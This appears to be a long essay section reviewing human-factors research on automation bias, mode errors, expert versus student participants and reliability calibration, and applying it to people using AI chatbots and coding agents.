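Sceptics can reply that none of this shows that people's minds work differently with assistants. Car ownership grew from a few thousand people to more than a billion without changing drivers' reaction times. The older parallels that Simkute and colleagues found for complaints about generative AI also support this reply. Sceptics can also explain most of the effects that the broken conditions might have with variables that classical researchers already used, such as workload, self-confidence and the operator's knowledge of the machine.

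Some evidence from Pak's own laboratory fits this reply. In one catlab experiment, people took a hard quiz with a chatbot that sometimes gave false information, and those with a polite chatbot were modestly better at detecting the falsehoods than those with a neutral one. In another, which used automation with no human-like personality, bad manners increased automation bias. The first experiment compared politeness with neutrality and the second compared good manners with bad, but manners affected how critically people used the machine in both, as one would expect if the same psychology were at work.

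The reply is right about scale, which is the weakest of the four conditions as a reason to expect a new psychology. It does not settle the other three, because the same mechanism can produce opposite results in different conditions. Water obeys the same physics at 2°C and 50°C, yet cooling makes it expand at 2°C and shrink at 50°C. Similarly, people's attention may be as limited as it always was, and the lumberjack effect may still shrink for a tenant who could not have written the letter herself. Someone who accepts that human psychology has not changed should therefore still want to see the experiments.

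A fairly small experiment would help. Researchers could recruit solicitors and tenants, give half of each group an assistant restricted to tenancy law and the other half a general-purpose one, and plant errors in some of the answers. Everyone would also write some letters without AI as a baseline. Comparing the four groups would show whether training protects people less when the assistant accepts any subject, which separate studies of training and of subject matter could not. Each further condition would double the number of groups, so researchers would need 16 to cover all four. They also could not vary whether a billion other people use the same tool.

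## Who took part in the classical studies, and who uses assistants now

Pak and colleagues say generative AI breaks four conditions, one of which is that users are trained. The experiments behind the lumberjack effect mostly didn't meet that condition either, since 14 of the 18 used students.

### The 18 experiments behind the lumberjack effect

Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues published the pooled analysis in 2014. They searched for experiments since 1990 in which people did a task with at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original researchers had reported effect sizes, so the team could not average them and used ranks instead.

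For each experiment, they ranked the versions of the automation from least to most automated, counting manual work as zero. They also ranked the results, scoring two versions as tied when the difference between them was not statistically significant. Then they calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A score of 1 means the measure rose with every step up in automation, −1 means it fell with every step, and 0 means the two were unrelated.

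| Measure | Experiments | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The two performance scores fit the lumberjack effect, but the evidence on workload and awareness is weaker. The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance, and the awareness result was only just significant.

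The trade-off was much steeper in six experiments that compared automation that only gathers or interprets information with automation that also picks the action. The scores were 0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down, but only two of the six experiments tested people after a breakdown, so the second figure is an average of two results. Onnasch's team concluded that people who still choose the action themselves stay aware enough to take over. A chatbot that drafts a tenant's letter belongs to the riskier kind of automation, which picks the action.

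In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning looked at who took part in the experiments. Both work on nuclear control rooms, and they doubted that the analysis applied there. Four of the experiments did not use students. One of these gave military personnel a task outside their expertise, and another gave them an imagined future task that only partly matched it. The other two tested airline pilots and air traffic controllers. More automation helped the pilots but had no significant effect on the controllers.

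Of these four, only the controllers' experiment tested people after a breakdown, so the harmful half of the lumberjack effect had been tested on professionals only once, with 20 participants. The controllers did somewhat better by hand than with an unreliable aid, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.14), and it counted as a tie under the ranking method. Onnasch's team reported that the trade-off did not depend on whether participants were students or experts, but with so few experts, they had little chance of detecting a difference.

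Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the pooled analysis may be a good guide to the kind of simple work students can learn in a few hours. They think we can learn very little from it about complex workplaces.

### A stuck valve in a nuclear simulator

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a working control room. The automation was a computerised procedure system that helped crews through the steps of a test. Eight crews each worked under four conditions, one manual and three with increasing degrees of automation.

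Each session began with a routine test of the plant's pressure relief system, which took about half an hour. The crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves, and one relief valve stuck open. The correct response was to close a separate block valve. A disturbance such as a leak followed, then an automatic reactor shutdown, and both made the stuck valve matter again.

Crews had better situation awareness with more automation. Their handling of the valve failure and their workload did not differ measurably between conditions. If the lumberjack effect held, crews with more automation should have handled the failure worse and known less about the plant.

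Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. Their most serious objection is that the valve failed but the procedure system did not. A working tool for managing faults could well make people better at managing them. In a proper test, the tool would suggest a wrong step or stop working halfway through.

The objection is good but not decisive. The stuck valve kept the plant from meeting the conditions for the next step, so the procedure system could not continue, and for the crew the automation had stopped working. Several aircraft accidents also began when a faulty sensor fed bad data to automation that was working correctly. Still, a stopped procedure is easier to notice than a wrong instruction, and the lumberjack effect should be worst when the instruction is wrong.

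Wickens and colleagues also point out that the experiment did not measure routine performance. Without that measure, we can't tell whether the higher degrees of automation helped the crews during normal operation, and so whether there was any benefit to weigh against a loss.

Wickens and colleagues also distrust the awareness measure. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers scored how well these ratings matched those of experts. But an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open or closed, as Wickens and colleagues point out. This is a fair complaint, though the pooled analysis also relied on an indirect measure when it counted omission and commission errors as signs of poor awareness.

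Their last main objection is that eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference. Jamieson and Skraaning answered it by adding data from two more scenarios, which by their calculation raised the chance of detecting an effect to 94%. Response times and task performance still did not differ (p = 0.78 and p = 0.70).

The operators were less happy with the automation than the measurements suggest. With more automation, they reported poorer cooperation with the system and more trouble keeping track of what was going on. According to Jamieson and Skraaning's figures in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, the effect on the cooperation ratings was larger than the rise in awareness. Wickens and colleagues think these ratings deserved more weight because they measure most directly what the lumberjack effect predicts. Operators may also have given poor ratings because they disliked an unfamiliar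 system.

The same slides cover an earlier experiment in another nuclear simulator, in which automated procedures made routine work more efficient and did not change awareness, workload or the handling of failures. Jamieson and Skraaning criticize student samples, but they are a little inconsistent about who counts as trained. They list this experiment in a table of work with professionals and describe its participants there as licensed operators, while elsewhere in the slides they say that most were engineers and that the participants worked alone instead of in crews.

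Other evidence from experts is mixed. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe had experts work with three realistic levels of automation in a complex simulation and concluded that the results supported some of the laboratory findings. Accident reports, such as those Endsley cites, show that experienced crews can lose track of what their automation is doing. But these reports leave out uneventful flights, so they cannot show whether a higher degree of automation made this more likely.

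Wickens and colleagues say it is an open question whether the findings hold in real workplaces, and that seems right. A research programme at the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, collects data on nuclear tasks from both novices and operators, which is sensible while nobody knows how well novices can stand in for operators.

### Students and airline pilots with the same fault

The evidence on automation bias covers both groups better. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the systems and recommended decisions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the people without it did better. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the 80 participants were student volunteers using a basic flight simulator, half with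 the computer's help.

A related experiment, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, compared responses to the same events with and without an aid. The omission errors came from having the aid, not from the students' boredom. When the aid made no error, participants who had it did modestly better. This pattern is much like the lumberjack effect, in people with no professional training.

Airline pilots make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of glass-cockpit aircraft, whose instruments appear on computer screens, fly scenarios that gave them chances to make omission and commission errors. When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they tended to remember cues that one would expect in such a situation but that had not been there. Students have no such expectations, so the pilots' experience may have made a mistake feel better supported than it was.

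The students and the pilots took part in different experiments, so the results show that both groups make these errors, but not that they make them equally often.

### What "trained" covers

When applied to pilots, "trained" covers skill in the task, knowledge of the machine, and accountability, meaning that they expect to answer for how they did the job. Other people may have some of these without the others.

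| Person | Skill in the task | Knowledge of the machine | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilot with an autopilot | High | Courses and practice on that equipment | To the airline, the regulator and the other pilot |
| Student in a laboratory experiment | A few hours' practice at most | Little beyond how often it fails | Little, and none after the session |
| Solicitor with an assistant | High in her own field | Varies, often self-taught | To clients and a regulator |
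| Tenant with an assistant | Usually low | Usually low | To nobody |

People skilled in a task have some protection against a machine's errors because they can notice a wrong answer and do the job without the machine. In the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions hurt very experienced radiologists much less than inexperienced ones. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, but the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias.

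Knowing a machine means knowing what it does and, above all, when it is likely to fail. Macquarie University's *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* points out that pilots go through retraining, simulator practice and certification when their cockpits get new automation, whereas drivers who buy a car with new automated features do not have to learn anything. Drivers also have only seconds to react, while pilots may have minutes. Most classical experiments also gave participants little chance to learn when the machine was likely to fail. The researchers scattered failures at random, so participants could learn only how often they happened. Professionals in the field can often learn which circumstances cause trouble and check more carefully when they see them.

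Telling people that they are accountable may not change how they use automation. When Mosier and colleagues told pilots that they would have to account for their performance, it made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation against other cues, and made fewer errors. This could reflect character, since a careful pilot is likely both to feel accountable and to check, so the finding does not show that changing pilots' attitudes would improve their checking. BrainFacts reports that in a hiring task with an AI tool, reminding people that the final decision was theirs did not help, but showing them several ratings of each candidate instead of a single overall score did.

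A consumer nearly always lacks knowledge of the machine. Whether she also lacks skill depends on the request. She usually has nobody to answer to, even when she has a lot to lose. The tenant could lose her home, so she has a strong reason to get the answer right, but no colleague will ask her how she checked it.

By this measure, the students in the classical experiments resembled today's users more than professionals did. That weakens the argument that the old findings cannot transfer because they came from trained people. The pooled analysis used student samples, which makes it a poor guide to nuclear plants but a somewhat better one to the public. The similarity is limited, because experimenters taught every student the task first, and the students who had to catch a faulty flight aid could find the correct readings on the instruments in front of them.

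### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

A University of Oxford trial shows what can happen without that preparation. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios from a set of ten. They asked which condition might explain the symptoms and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned people to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, any source they liked. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

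| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | About 47% | No worse than the people using the models |

A chatbot could name a relevant condition 19 times out of 20, but people using it did so about one time in three. They would have done better using whatever they normally use.

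Automation bias cannot explain most of this gap, because somebody who gave the model the whole scenario and copied its answer would have scored very well on the first question. In the conversations, people often left out details from the scenario, so the model had only a partial account. The models' replies also included a relevant condition more often than people's final answers did. This is closer to under-reliance than over-reliance, or at least to not knowing which part of a reply to rely on.

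The missing details also qualify Pak and colleagues' point that generative AI automates all four stages. A chatbot has only the symptoms that the patient types in, so people in this trial still did much of the information acquisition, and many did it badly, leaving out details that a doctor would have asked about.

The trial tested only the benefit side of the lumberjack effect, since the researchers planted no errors. In the pooled analysis, whose participants were mostly students, more automation generally went with better performance while the automation worked. The Oxford participants got no such benefit. The students' automation generally got its data from the simulation, so nobody had to describe the problem to it, which may be why the students could benefit from it after brief practice.

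The participants were describing someone else's symptoms from a sheet, so the results may not hold for real patients, who can report details that no scenario contains or leave out more because they are frightened. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Higher scores on medical exams would not be evidence of that, because Bean and colleagues found that neither standard tests of medical knowledge nor conversations with simulated patients predicted the failures they saw with real people.

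The trial also does not show that a lack of medical skill caused the trouble, because no doctors used the same chatbots on the same scenarios. In the dermatology study of CORA, physicians did better after seeing the assistant's answer, which suggests that skill helps people benefit from good advice. However, CORA answered set questions, so the physicians did not have to describe a case to it in their own words.

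### Whether AI training helps

Consumers nearly always lack knowledge of the machine, so the obvious remedy is to teach them about it. Classical work partly supports this. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone, under different instructions. Training that explained automation bias and the errors it causes reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and having a second person present reduced neither.

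The split makes sense because people who have learned to distrust a machine's advice can check the advice it gives, but nothing prompts them to look for what it leaves out. These omissions may be the greater worry for users of assistants. A warning to check a chatbot's answers could lead a tenant to look up a quoted statute, but it would not alert the tenant to a filing deadline missing from the answer.

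There is little evidence on this from studies of language models. The trial by Qazi and colleagues cannot show whether the physicians' AI training helped them. Anand and Idan (2026) come closer to the question in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*. They asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, most of them engineering undergraduates, to spend at least three hours a day for three days teaching themselves how language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and others could use anything except a language model. All the students took an exam before and after.

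On average the ChatGPT group did better, but the gains were very uneven. "AI interaction competence" predicted who gained, while grades and prior knowledge did not. Anand and Idan use the term for the ability to get useful output from a model, filter it and verify it. Students low in this skill gained little, and some may have done worse than they would have without the AI.

This fits the Oxford trial, where people had trouble giving the chatbot the necessary information and picking out the useful part of its reply. It also suggests that skill with an assistant is distinct from general ability, which would be good news if people can learn it quickly. But Anand and Idan did not randomly assign the skill. Students who had it may have differed in other ways, such as how much they cared about the subject. The subject was language models, which probably interest people who use them well.

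The experiment included randomly assigned help for beginners using ChatGPT. One group got an extra hour a day, another could study together, and a third received a roadmap of the essential topics in order. The roadmap made results less uneven. Because it taught the subject rather than how to use ChatGPT, it is, if anything, evidence for teaching people the task. Anand and Idan advise firms to give staff short training in using AI, but no group in their experiment received any.

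## Predicting a system that has no fixed modes

Teaching people about a machine is easiest when its behaviour follows rules they can learn. Classical automation mostly has such rules because it has modes. A pilot predicts an autopilot's behaviour by checking its mode, recalling the rule for that mode, and applying it to the current situation. In altitude hold, for example, the pilot expects a gentle descent after a gust lifts the aircraft.

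*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a paper in NASA's archive, attributes mode problems to misidentifying the current mode and failing to understand or predict its behavior. Operators also need to know what will make the system leave a mode. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) therefore advises designers to display the current mode, its goals and the conditions that will change it.

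### Mode error and mode awareness

A user makes a mode error by taking an action that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another, such as typing a password with caps lock on. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, treats this as a joint breakdown because it requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine that treats the same input differently in different modes.

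Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied pilots of highly automated airliners in the early 1990s, thought this idea was too narrow. Simple devices change mode only when the user switches them, but the newer autopilots also changed mode by themselves, for instance on reaching a programmed altitude or to keep the aircraft within safe limits. A pilot could therefore lose track of the current mode without having touched anything. Sarter and Woods used the term mode awareness for the ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next.

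In one study, 20 airline pilots flew a simulated flight that included several awkward events. When the pilots had to abort a takeoff, 13 did not realise that the automatic throttle was controlling the thrust, and only four managed the automation entirely correctly. In the discussion afterwards, one pilot said, "I never knew that I did not know this." Fixed modes make prediction possible, but even trained people often fail at it. In *Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks*, a review of 20 years of research, Sarter names poor feedback and inadequate mental models (people's working ideas of how a system behaves) among the main causes.

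### The crash near Strasbourg

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 flown by the French airline Air Inter was approaching Strasbourg with 96 people on board. According to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, the captain had briefed a descent path of 3.3 degrees.

The autopilot had two descent modes. The pilot set an angle in degrees in one and a vertical speed in feet per minute in the other. Both modes used the same knob and display window, and a button switched between them. An angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3", and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-33" because the display left off the last two zeros.

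The aircraft descended at about 3,300 feet per minute, whereas an aircraft on a 3.3-degree path at 150 knots would descend at only about 880. About 30 seconds into the descent, the captain said they needed to watch it. About 15 seconds later the aircraft hit a mountain, and 87 people died.

The investigators could not prove that the crew had confused the modes, but they judged this quite probable and a fault in the control unit very improbable. The two pilots had also never flown together, and they left out required callouts and concentrated on lining up with the runway. The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system, which French rules did not then require. BEA's *Rapport de la commission d'enquête*, the official French report, also records that the captain had flown 8,806 hours, but only 162 of them on the A320.

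Even if the crew confused the modes, the autopilot followed its rule. Anyone who knew it was in vertical speed mode could have predicted the descent, and the display showed the mode's name near the number. The hazard therefore had a clear description and a clear remedy. Within a month, the French aviation authority had warned airlines that crews could confuse the two modes, as the Commission of Investigation noted in *Recommendations Concerning the Crew*. Later displays show the vertical speed in full, as "-3300".

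In its *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface*, the inquiry said that lapses in cross-checking could recur however well crews were trained, and asked for clearer displays of autopilot modes on all new-generation aircraft.

### What settles an assistant's reply

When a tenant asks an AI assistant whether her landlord can keep her deposit because of a stained carpet, the language model takes in text and calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The program randomly draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The reply therefore depends on the input text, the model and the random draws.

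Besides her question, the text usually contains the earlier messages in the conversation, notes that the assistant has stored about her, and instructions from the company that runs it. The company also decides which model handles the request and can replace or adjust that model at any time.

| What settles the reply | How it could affect the tenant | Can she see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Her wording | "He's breaking the law, isn't he?" may get a more sympathetic answer than "Can he do this?" | Yes, but not which words made the difference |
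| Earlier messages | An earlier remark that she spilled the wine counts against her | Yes, by scrolling up |
| Stored memory | An old note that she lives in England brings in English rules after she has moved to Scotland | Sometimes, if she finds the right settings |
| Hidden instructions | The company has told the model to keep answers short, so the reply omits a condition | Usually not |
| Routing between models | A weaker model answers, or the same model reasons for less time | Sometimes, from a label |
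| Updates | A new version is less inclined to agree with her | Only if she reads the release notes |
| Random sampling | A second attempt mentions a deadline that the first left out | Only by asking again |

Small random differences add up quickly. If a second attempt has a 99% chance of choosing the same word as the first at each step, the chance that all 300 words of a reply will match is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. Most differences will be harmless changes of phrasing. However, if one reply begins with "Yes" and the other with "It depends", the model continues from those different openings, and the advice may differ too. Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026), in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*, advise people to treat each reply as a sample from a range of possible replies.

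They also point out that a model does not learn from its conversations as they happen. If the tenant corrects a mistake, the correction stays in the text of that conversation and can improve later replies there, but it won't affect her next conversation unless the assistant stores it in memory. She may expect it to carry over, because a human adviser would remember.

Many people do not know how an assistant's memory works either. Among the participants in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), one was unsure whether a memory function existed, and another thought it was a way to upload documents. An AI researcher in the study had never used the function.

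Updates are rarely secret, but users can easily miss them. On 10 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an update to make GPT-5.2 Instant's replies more measured, and three days later it retired several older models. OpenAI says it later updated GPT-5.6 Sol to offer a correction when simply agreeing would not be useful. Even if that is an improvement, a tenant who had learned to discount the model's agreement would now discount it too much. The model can also change while its menu label stays the same. OpenAI says in its guide for organisations that the model behind "Instant" may change as newer ones arrive.

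### Whether the idea of a mode still helps

One view is that an assistant has no modes to be aware of. A mode is useful because it recurs, so a pilot needs to learn its rule only once. Even if each combination of model, hidden instructions, memory and conversation counted as a mode, the tenant would almost never meet the same one twice, so she could not learn its rule. If a combination did recur, random sampling could still produce a different reply.

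The opposing view is that AI assistants do have modes in the ordinary sense, because companies have added settings that change what the same request does. *VibeJam* (2026) describes a web-development tool whose AI assistant has agent, chat and plan modes. If a user types "make the header blue", agent mode changes the code, chat mode answers in words, and plan mode produces a plan for the user to edit. Plan modes are now common in coding agents, according to *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), which lists Claude Code, VS Code and Cursor.

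ChatGPT has a menu of reasoning settings, from Instant to Pro, which set how much the model works on a problem before replying. According to OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.5, Instant could switch to Thinking by itself for a complex request, and users might not see any sign of this if the reasoning was brief. Sarter and Woods worried about this kind of change, because the system starts it and the display may not show it. According to a more recent OpenAI guide, Instant no longer switches to a higher level by itself for Plus and Pro subscribers, though ChatGPT can still switch automatically for safety. Subscribers using ChatGPT's voice feature also used to drop to a smaller model when they reached a limit, until OpenAI ended this in September (OpenAI, 2026).

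The recent guide also warns that asking ChatGPT to "think harder" will not change the level. Pilots made a similar mistake in Sarter and Woods's experiment. Some entered a new target, such as an altitude, but forgot to engage a mode that would pursue it, and were surprised when the aircraft did not respond. Five of the six pilots new to this type of cockpit did this at least once, compared with two of the 14 experienced ones. A human colleague would have understood what they wanted. The mistake is even more natural with a chatbot, because it can respond appropriately to nearly everything else the user types.

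Settings for AI agents have more serious consequences. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* defines the permission modes of its coding agent, Claude Code, by the actions the agent can take without asking. In Manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews the actions instead of the user. A user who believes the agent is in Manual mode may give a vague instruction and expect a chance to say no. If the agent is in auto mode, it may act without giving the user that chance.

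Anthropic shows the active mode in a status bar, and users press Shift+Tab to cycle through the modes. This gives better feedback than a hidden switch, but the A320 also had one button for changing modes and showed the active one near the digits. Mode problems can also affect the agent itself. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent that sometimes failed to leave its plan mode and could not edit anything until a person intervened. The developers removed the separate mode, as Sarter and Woods advised designers to do where possible.

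The second view is right about these settings, and the classical advice on displays and mode changes applies to them with little adjustment. The documentation shows that mode errors are possible, but not that they are common. Researchers could find out how common they are by using Sarter and Woods's method of interrupting people at work and asking which mode is active and what will happen next.

The first view is right about the content of the replies. A user who knows that a coding agent is in Manual mode has good reason to expect it to ask before editing a file, but cannot predict from the mode whether the edit will be any good. Similarly, a higher reasoning setting probably improves the tenant's chances of a correct answer about the carpet, but she cannot predict the answer from the setting the way a pilot could predict the aircraft's rate of descent from "-3300".

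With agents, the gap covers actions as well as words. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists "limited visibility" among the ways agents fail their users, meaning that users cannot tell what an agent is doing, has done or plans to do next. Earl Wiener, an early researcher on cockpit automation, used to say that pilots most often asked what the automation was doing, why it was doing that, and what it would do next. Users of agents face much the same questions, but an agent's next step may not follow from any rule a display could show.

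### Do better mental models change what people do?

People differ in how they understand assistants. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes research by Rapp and colleagues on reactions to nonsensical replies. People with a computing background or long experience of language models treated such a reply as an error and carried on, while novices thought the model was acting on its own and found this uncanny and frightening.

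Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested whether a video could change how people think of language models and how they use them. They randomly assigned 604 American adults to watch either no video or one of under five minutes that presented the models as machines, tools or companions. Each person then answered eight hard, two-choice factual questions, reading a reply from a fictitious assistant called Theta before each answer. Half of Theta's replies were wrong, and half contradicted themselves.

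The companion video made people attribute more mental abilities to language models, but it had no measurable effect on how much they relied on Theta. People gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, with the four groups ranging from 74% to 77%. They noticed contradictions, agreeing with 85% of the consistent replies and 62% of the inconsistent ones. In the group that had seen the machine video, the drop was larger, from 87% to 57%. Thinking of the assistant as a machine apparently made people somewhat more alert to contradictions. That alertness could do little to help them catch wrong replies that were consistent, and people agreed with Theta no less often when it was wrong.

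Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, studied training that comes closer to what a pilot learns. They had 48 people with little experience of AI writing tools write a cover letter with an assistant that offered up to five suggestions at a time. The researchers deliberately put a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions. Half of the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The rest watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it worked, including how a language model generated the suggestions and how the program filtered them.

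The longer video improved people's understanding but did not measurably change how often they requested, accepted or edited suggestions. People who watched it made more errors per word in their letters than the other group, a moderate difference (d = 0.67), and accepted more faulty suggestions relative to letter length. Rismani and colleagues think that understanding the system may have led people to trust it too much.

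Only 10 of the 24 people who saw the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 16 of the 24 in the other group. The researchers found no sign that this difference explained who accepted faulty suggestions, but they had too few participants to rule it out. The safest conclusion is that the explanation did not help.

This differs from findings on classical automation. Rismani and colleagues cite research in which drivers who understood the logic of adaptive cruise control were better at overriding it than drivers who knew only how to operate it. The difference may lie in what the knowledge lets people predict. A driver who knows that the system switches off below a certain speed knows when to brake. Writers could not learn from the nine-minute video which of the five suggestions had a mistake, so they had to read the suggestions to find out.

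Rismani and colleagues add that updates make it hard to say what a correct mental model of an assistant would be. They suggest that designers rely less on explanations and more on features that let people steer the assistant and notice poor suggestions. In interviews, participants in both groups said they felt in control because they could choose when to ask for suggestions and could reject or edit them. But some accepted suggestions with obvious errors and apparently left the errors in.

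## Whether one reliability figure can describe an assistant

A writer who cannot tell which of an assistant's suggestions contain mistakes could still use it sensibly if she knew how often it made them. Classical researchers described alarms and other aids that give only a best guess by their reliability, the share of cases each aid gets right, and compared people's trust with that figure.

Trust is calibrated when it matches a system's reliability, so calibrating it requires a reliability figure. A collision warning can have a single figure, but an assistant's reliability depends heavily on what people ask it to do.

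### The 70% line

An aid that looks for problems is right when it warns of a real one (a hit) or stays silent when there is none (a correct rejection). It is wrong when it gives a false alarm or misses a problem. Its reliability is the number of hits and correct rejections divided by the total number of cases.

Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon used this figure in 2007 to estimate how unreliable an aid can be before people do better without it. From 16 studies, they collected 35 comparisons between working with an imperfect aid and working without one. They scored a comparison +1 if the aid helped significantly, −1 if it hurt significantly and 0 if the difference was not significant, with a few stronger cases scored +2 or −2. They fitted a straight line to the scores. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.77), below which an aid was more likely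 to hurt than to help.

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues repeated the exercise with a stricter method in *Separation Management* (2012), a report for the FAA. They measured the size of each effect instead of only its significance, and dropped studies without a proper comparison. That left 34 comparisons from 12 studies, and the line crossed zero at a reliability of 0.65 (confidence interval 0.39 to 0.72). They also tried other figures, such as the share of warnings that are true, but only overall reliability was clearly related to how well people performed.

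The evidence that a poor aid is worse than none is thin. Only two of the 12 studies found that any aid did harm, and the same research group ran both, with very similar tasks. Without those two studies, Rein and colleagues could not have estimated a crossing point. The 70% line is a rough estimate from a few tasks, and a designer should not use it as a pass mark.

The people in these studies could also see the raw information and do the task unaided, which many users of assistants cannot. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a dissertation on how people use fallible aids, describes a standard that accounts for this, under which people trust an aid appropriately if they trust it only when it is more accurate than they are. By that standard, a tenant who would find the right rule 30% of the time should use a chatbot that finds it 60% of the time, but a solicitor who would find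 it 95% of the time should not.

People respond to reliability, at least roughly. In a pooled analysis, Schuler found that people more often followed an aid's warnings without checking them when more of the warnings were true, and checked more when the aid performed worse. However, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* notes that people may keep depending on an aid after its reliability falls below about 0.75, even if they would do better to ignore it.

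### Which cases count

Rein and colleagues needed a crossing point because the FAA wanted to show air traffic controllers more of the warnings from a tool called Conflict Probe, which predicts up to 20 minutes ahead that two aircraft will come too close together. Whether the tool's reliability exceeded the crossing point depended on which pairs of aircraft they counted. Engineers had tested it on about 17,000 pairs that came within 25 nautical miles horizontally and 4,000 feet vertically. Most of those pairs were never in danger, and the tool correctly gave no warning about them. Its reliability was above the confidence interval for the crossing point when Rein and colleagues counted all these correct non-warnings, and below it when they counted none.

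Suppose there are 100 real conflicts, and a tool warns of 70 of them and also gives 100 false alarms. Its accuracy is 35% (70 of 200 cases) if correct rejections are left out, but 87% (870 of 1,000) if the test also includes 800 pairs for which it correctly gave no warning.

The classical figure was therefore already an average over cases that somebody had selected. But Conflict Probe performed a single task, so there was a sensible way to settle the argument over which cases to count, and Rein and colleagues recommended asking working controllers which pairs of aircraft mattered. Nobody could draw up an equivalent list for an assistant that accepts any request.

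### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Trust can match an average and still be wrong in most particular cases. Lee and See therefore add two other measures to calibration.

Resolution is how precisely trust follows differences in capability. If one aid is right 60% of the time and another 98%, a user who expects 85% from the first and 90% from the second has trust with poor resolution. Lee and See also distinguish two kinds of specificity. Trust is functionally specific when it reflects how well each function or mode works, and temporally specific when it follows moment-to-moment changes in the system's ability.

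Suppose an assistant gets 98% of emails right and 60% of legal citations. An office manager asks for four emails for every citation, so she sees it succeed 90.4% of the time (0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 60). A tenant preparing for a hearing asks for four citations for every email and sees it succeed 67.6% of the time. The same assistant is therefore well above the 70% line for the manager and just below it for the tenant.

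Each of them could trust the assistant exactly as much as her own figure warrants and still misjudge particular replies. If the manager gives every reply a 90% chance of being right, she overestimates the citations by 30 percentage points and slightly underestimates the emails. Because she rarely asks for citations, she has few chances to discover how much less reliable they are.

People can achieve functional specificity more easily when a machine has a fixed list of functions, but they may fail even then. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice had 36 people monitor two gauges during a simulated drone mission. Each gauge had its own automated aid, one more reliable than the other. The data suggested that participants did not evaluate the two aids separately. The office manager has a harder job because she has to decide where one kind of task ends and another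 begins. A letter to a landlord that quotes a statute is both an email and a legal citation, and she may think of it as the kind of task she trusts the assistant to do.

### When users choose the questions

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, put the problem into mathematical terms. Let x be a question, f a model and f(x) the model's answer. Let t(x, f(x)) be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a machine with one job, the developer can estimate what share of all questions each question will make up, written p(x). The machine's reliability is then the sum, over all questions, of

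p(x) · t(x, f(x)).

People choose what to ask a general-purpose model, and they choose partly by what they think it can do. Vafa and colleagues therefore replace p(x) with h(x | f), the share that question x has among the questions people put to model f:

h(x | f) · t(x, f(x)).

The manager's mix of 80% emails and 20% citations is an example of h. Because h depends on the model, a new version can change what users ask for as well as how well the assistant does it. Suppose an update raises the assistant's success rate to 99% on emails and 65% on citations. If the manager is impressed and starts asking for as many citations as emails, her average success rate falls from 90.4% to 82%, even though the assistant has improved at both.

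Vafa and colleagues compare two models, neither perfect nor useless, where the stronger one correctly answers everything the weaker one does. The stronger model can never score lower on a fixed set of questions. But they prove that when people choose the questions, for any such pair there is some pattern of choices that gives the weaker model the higher score.

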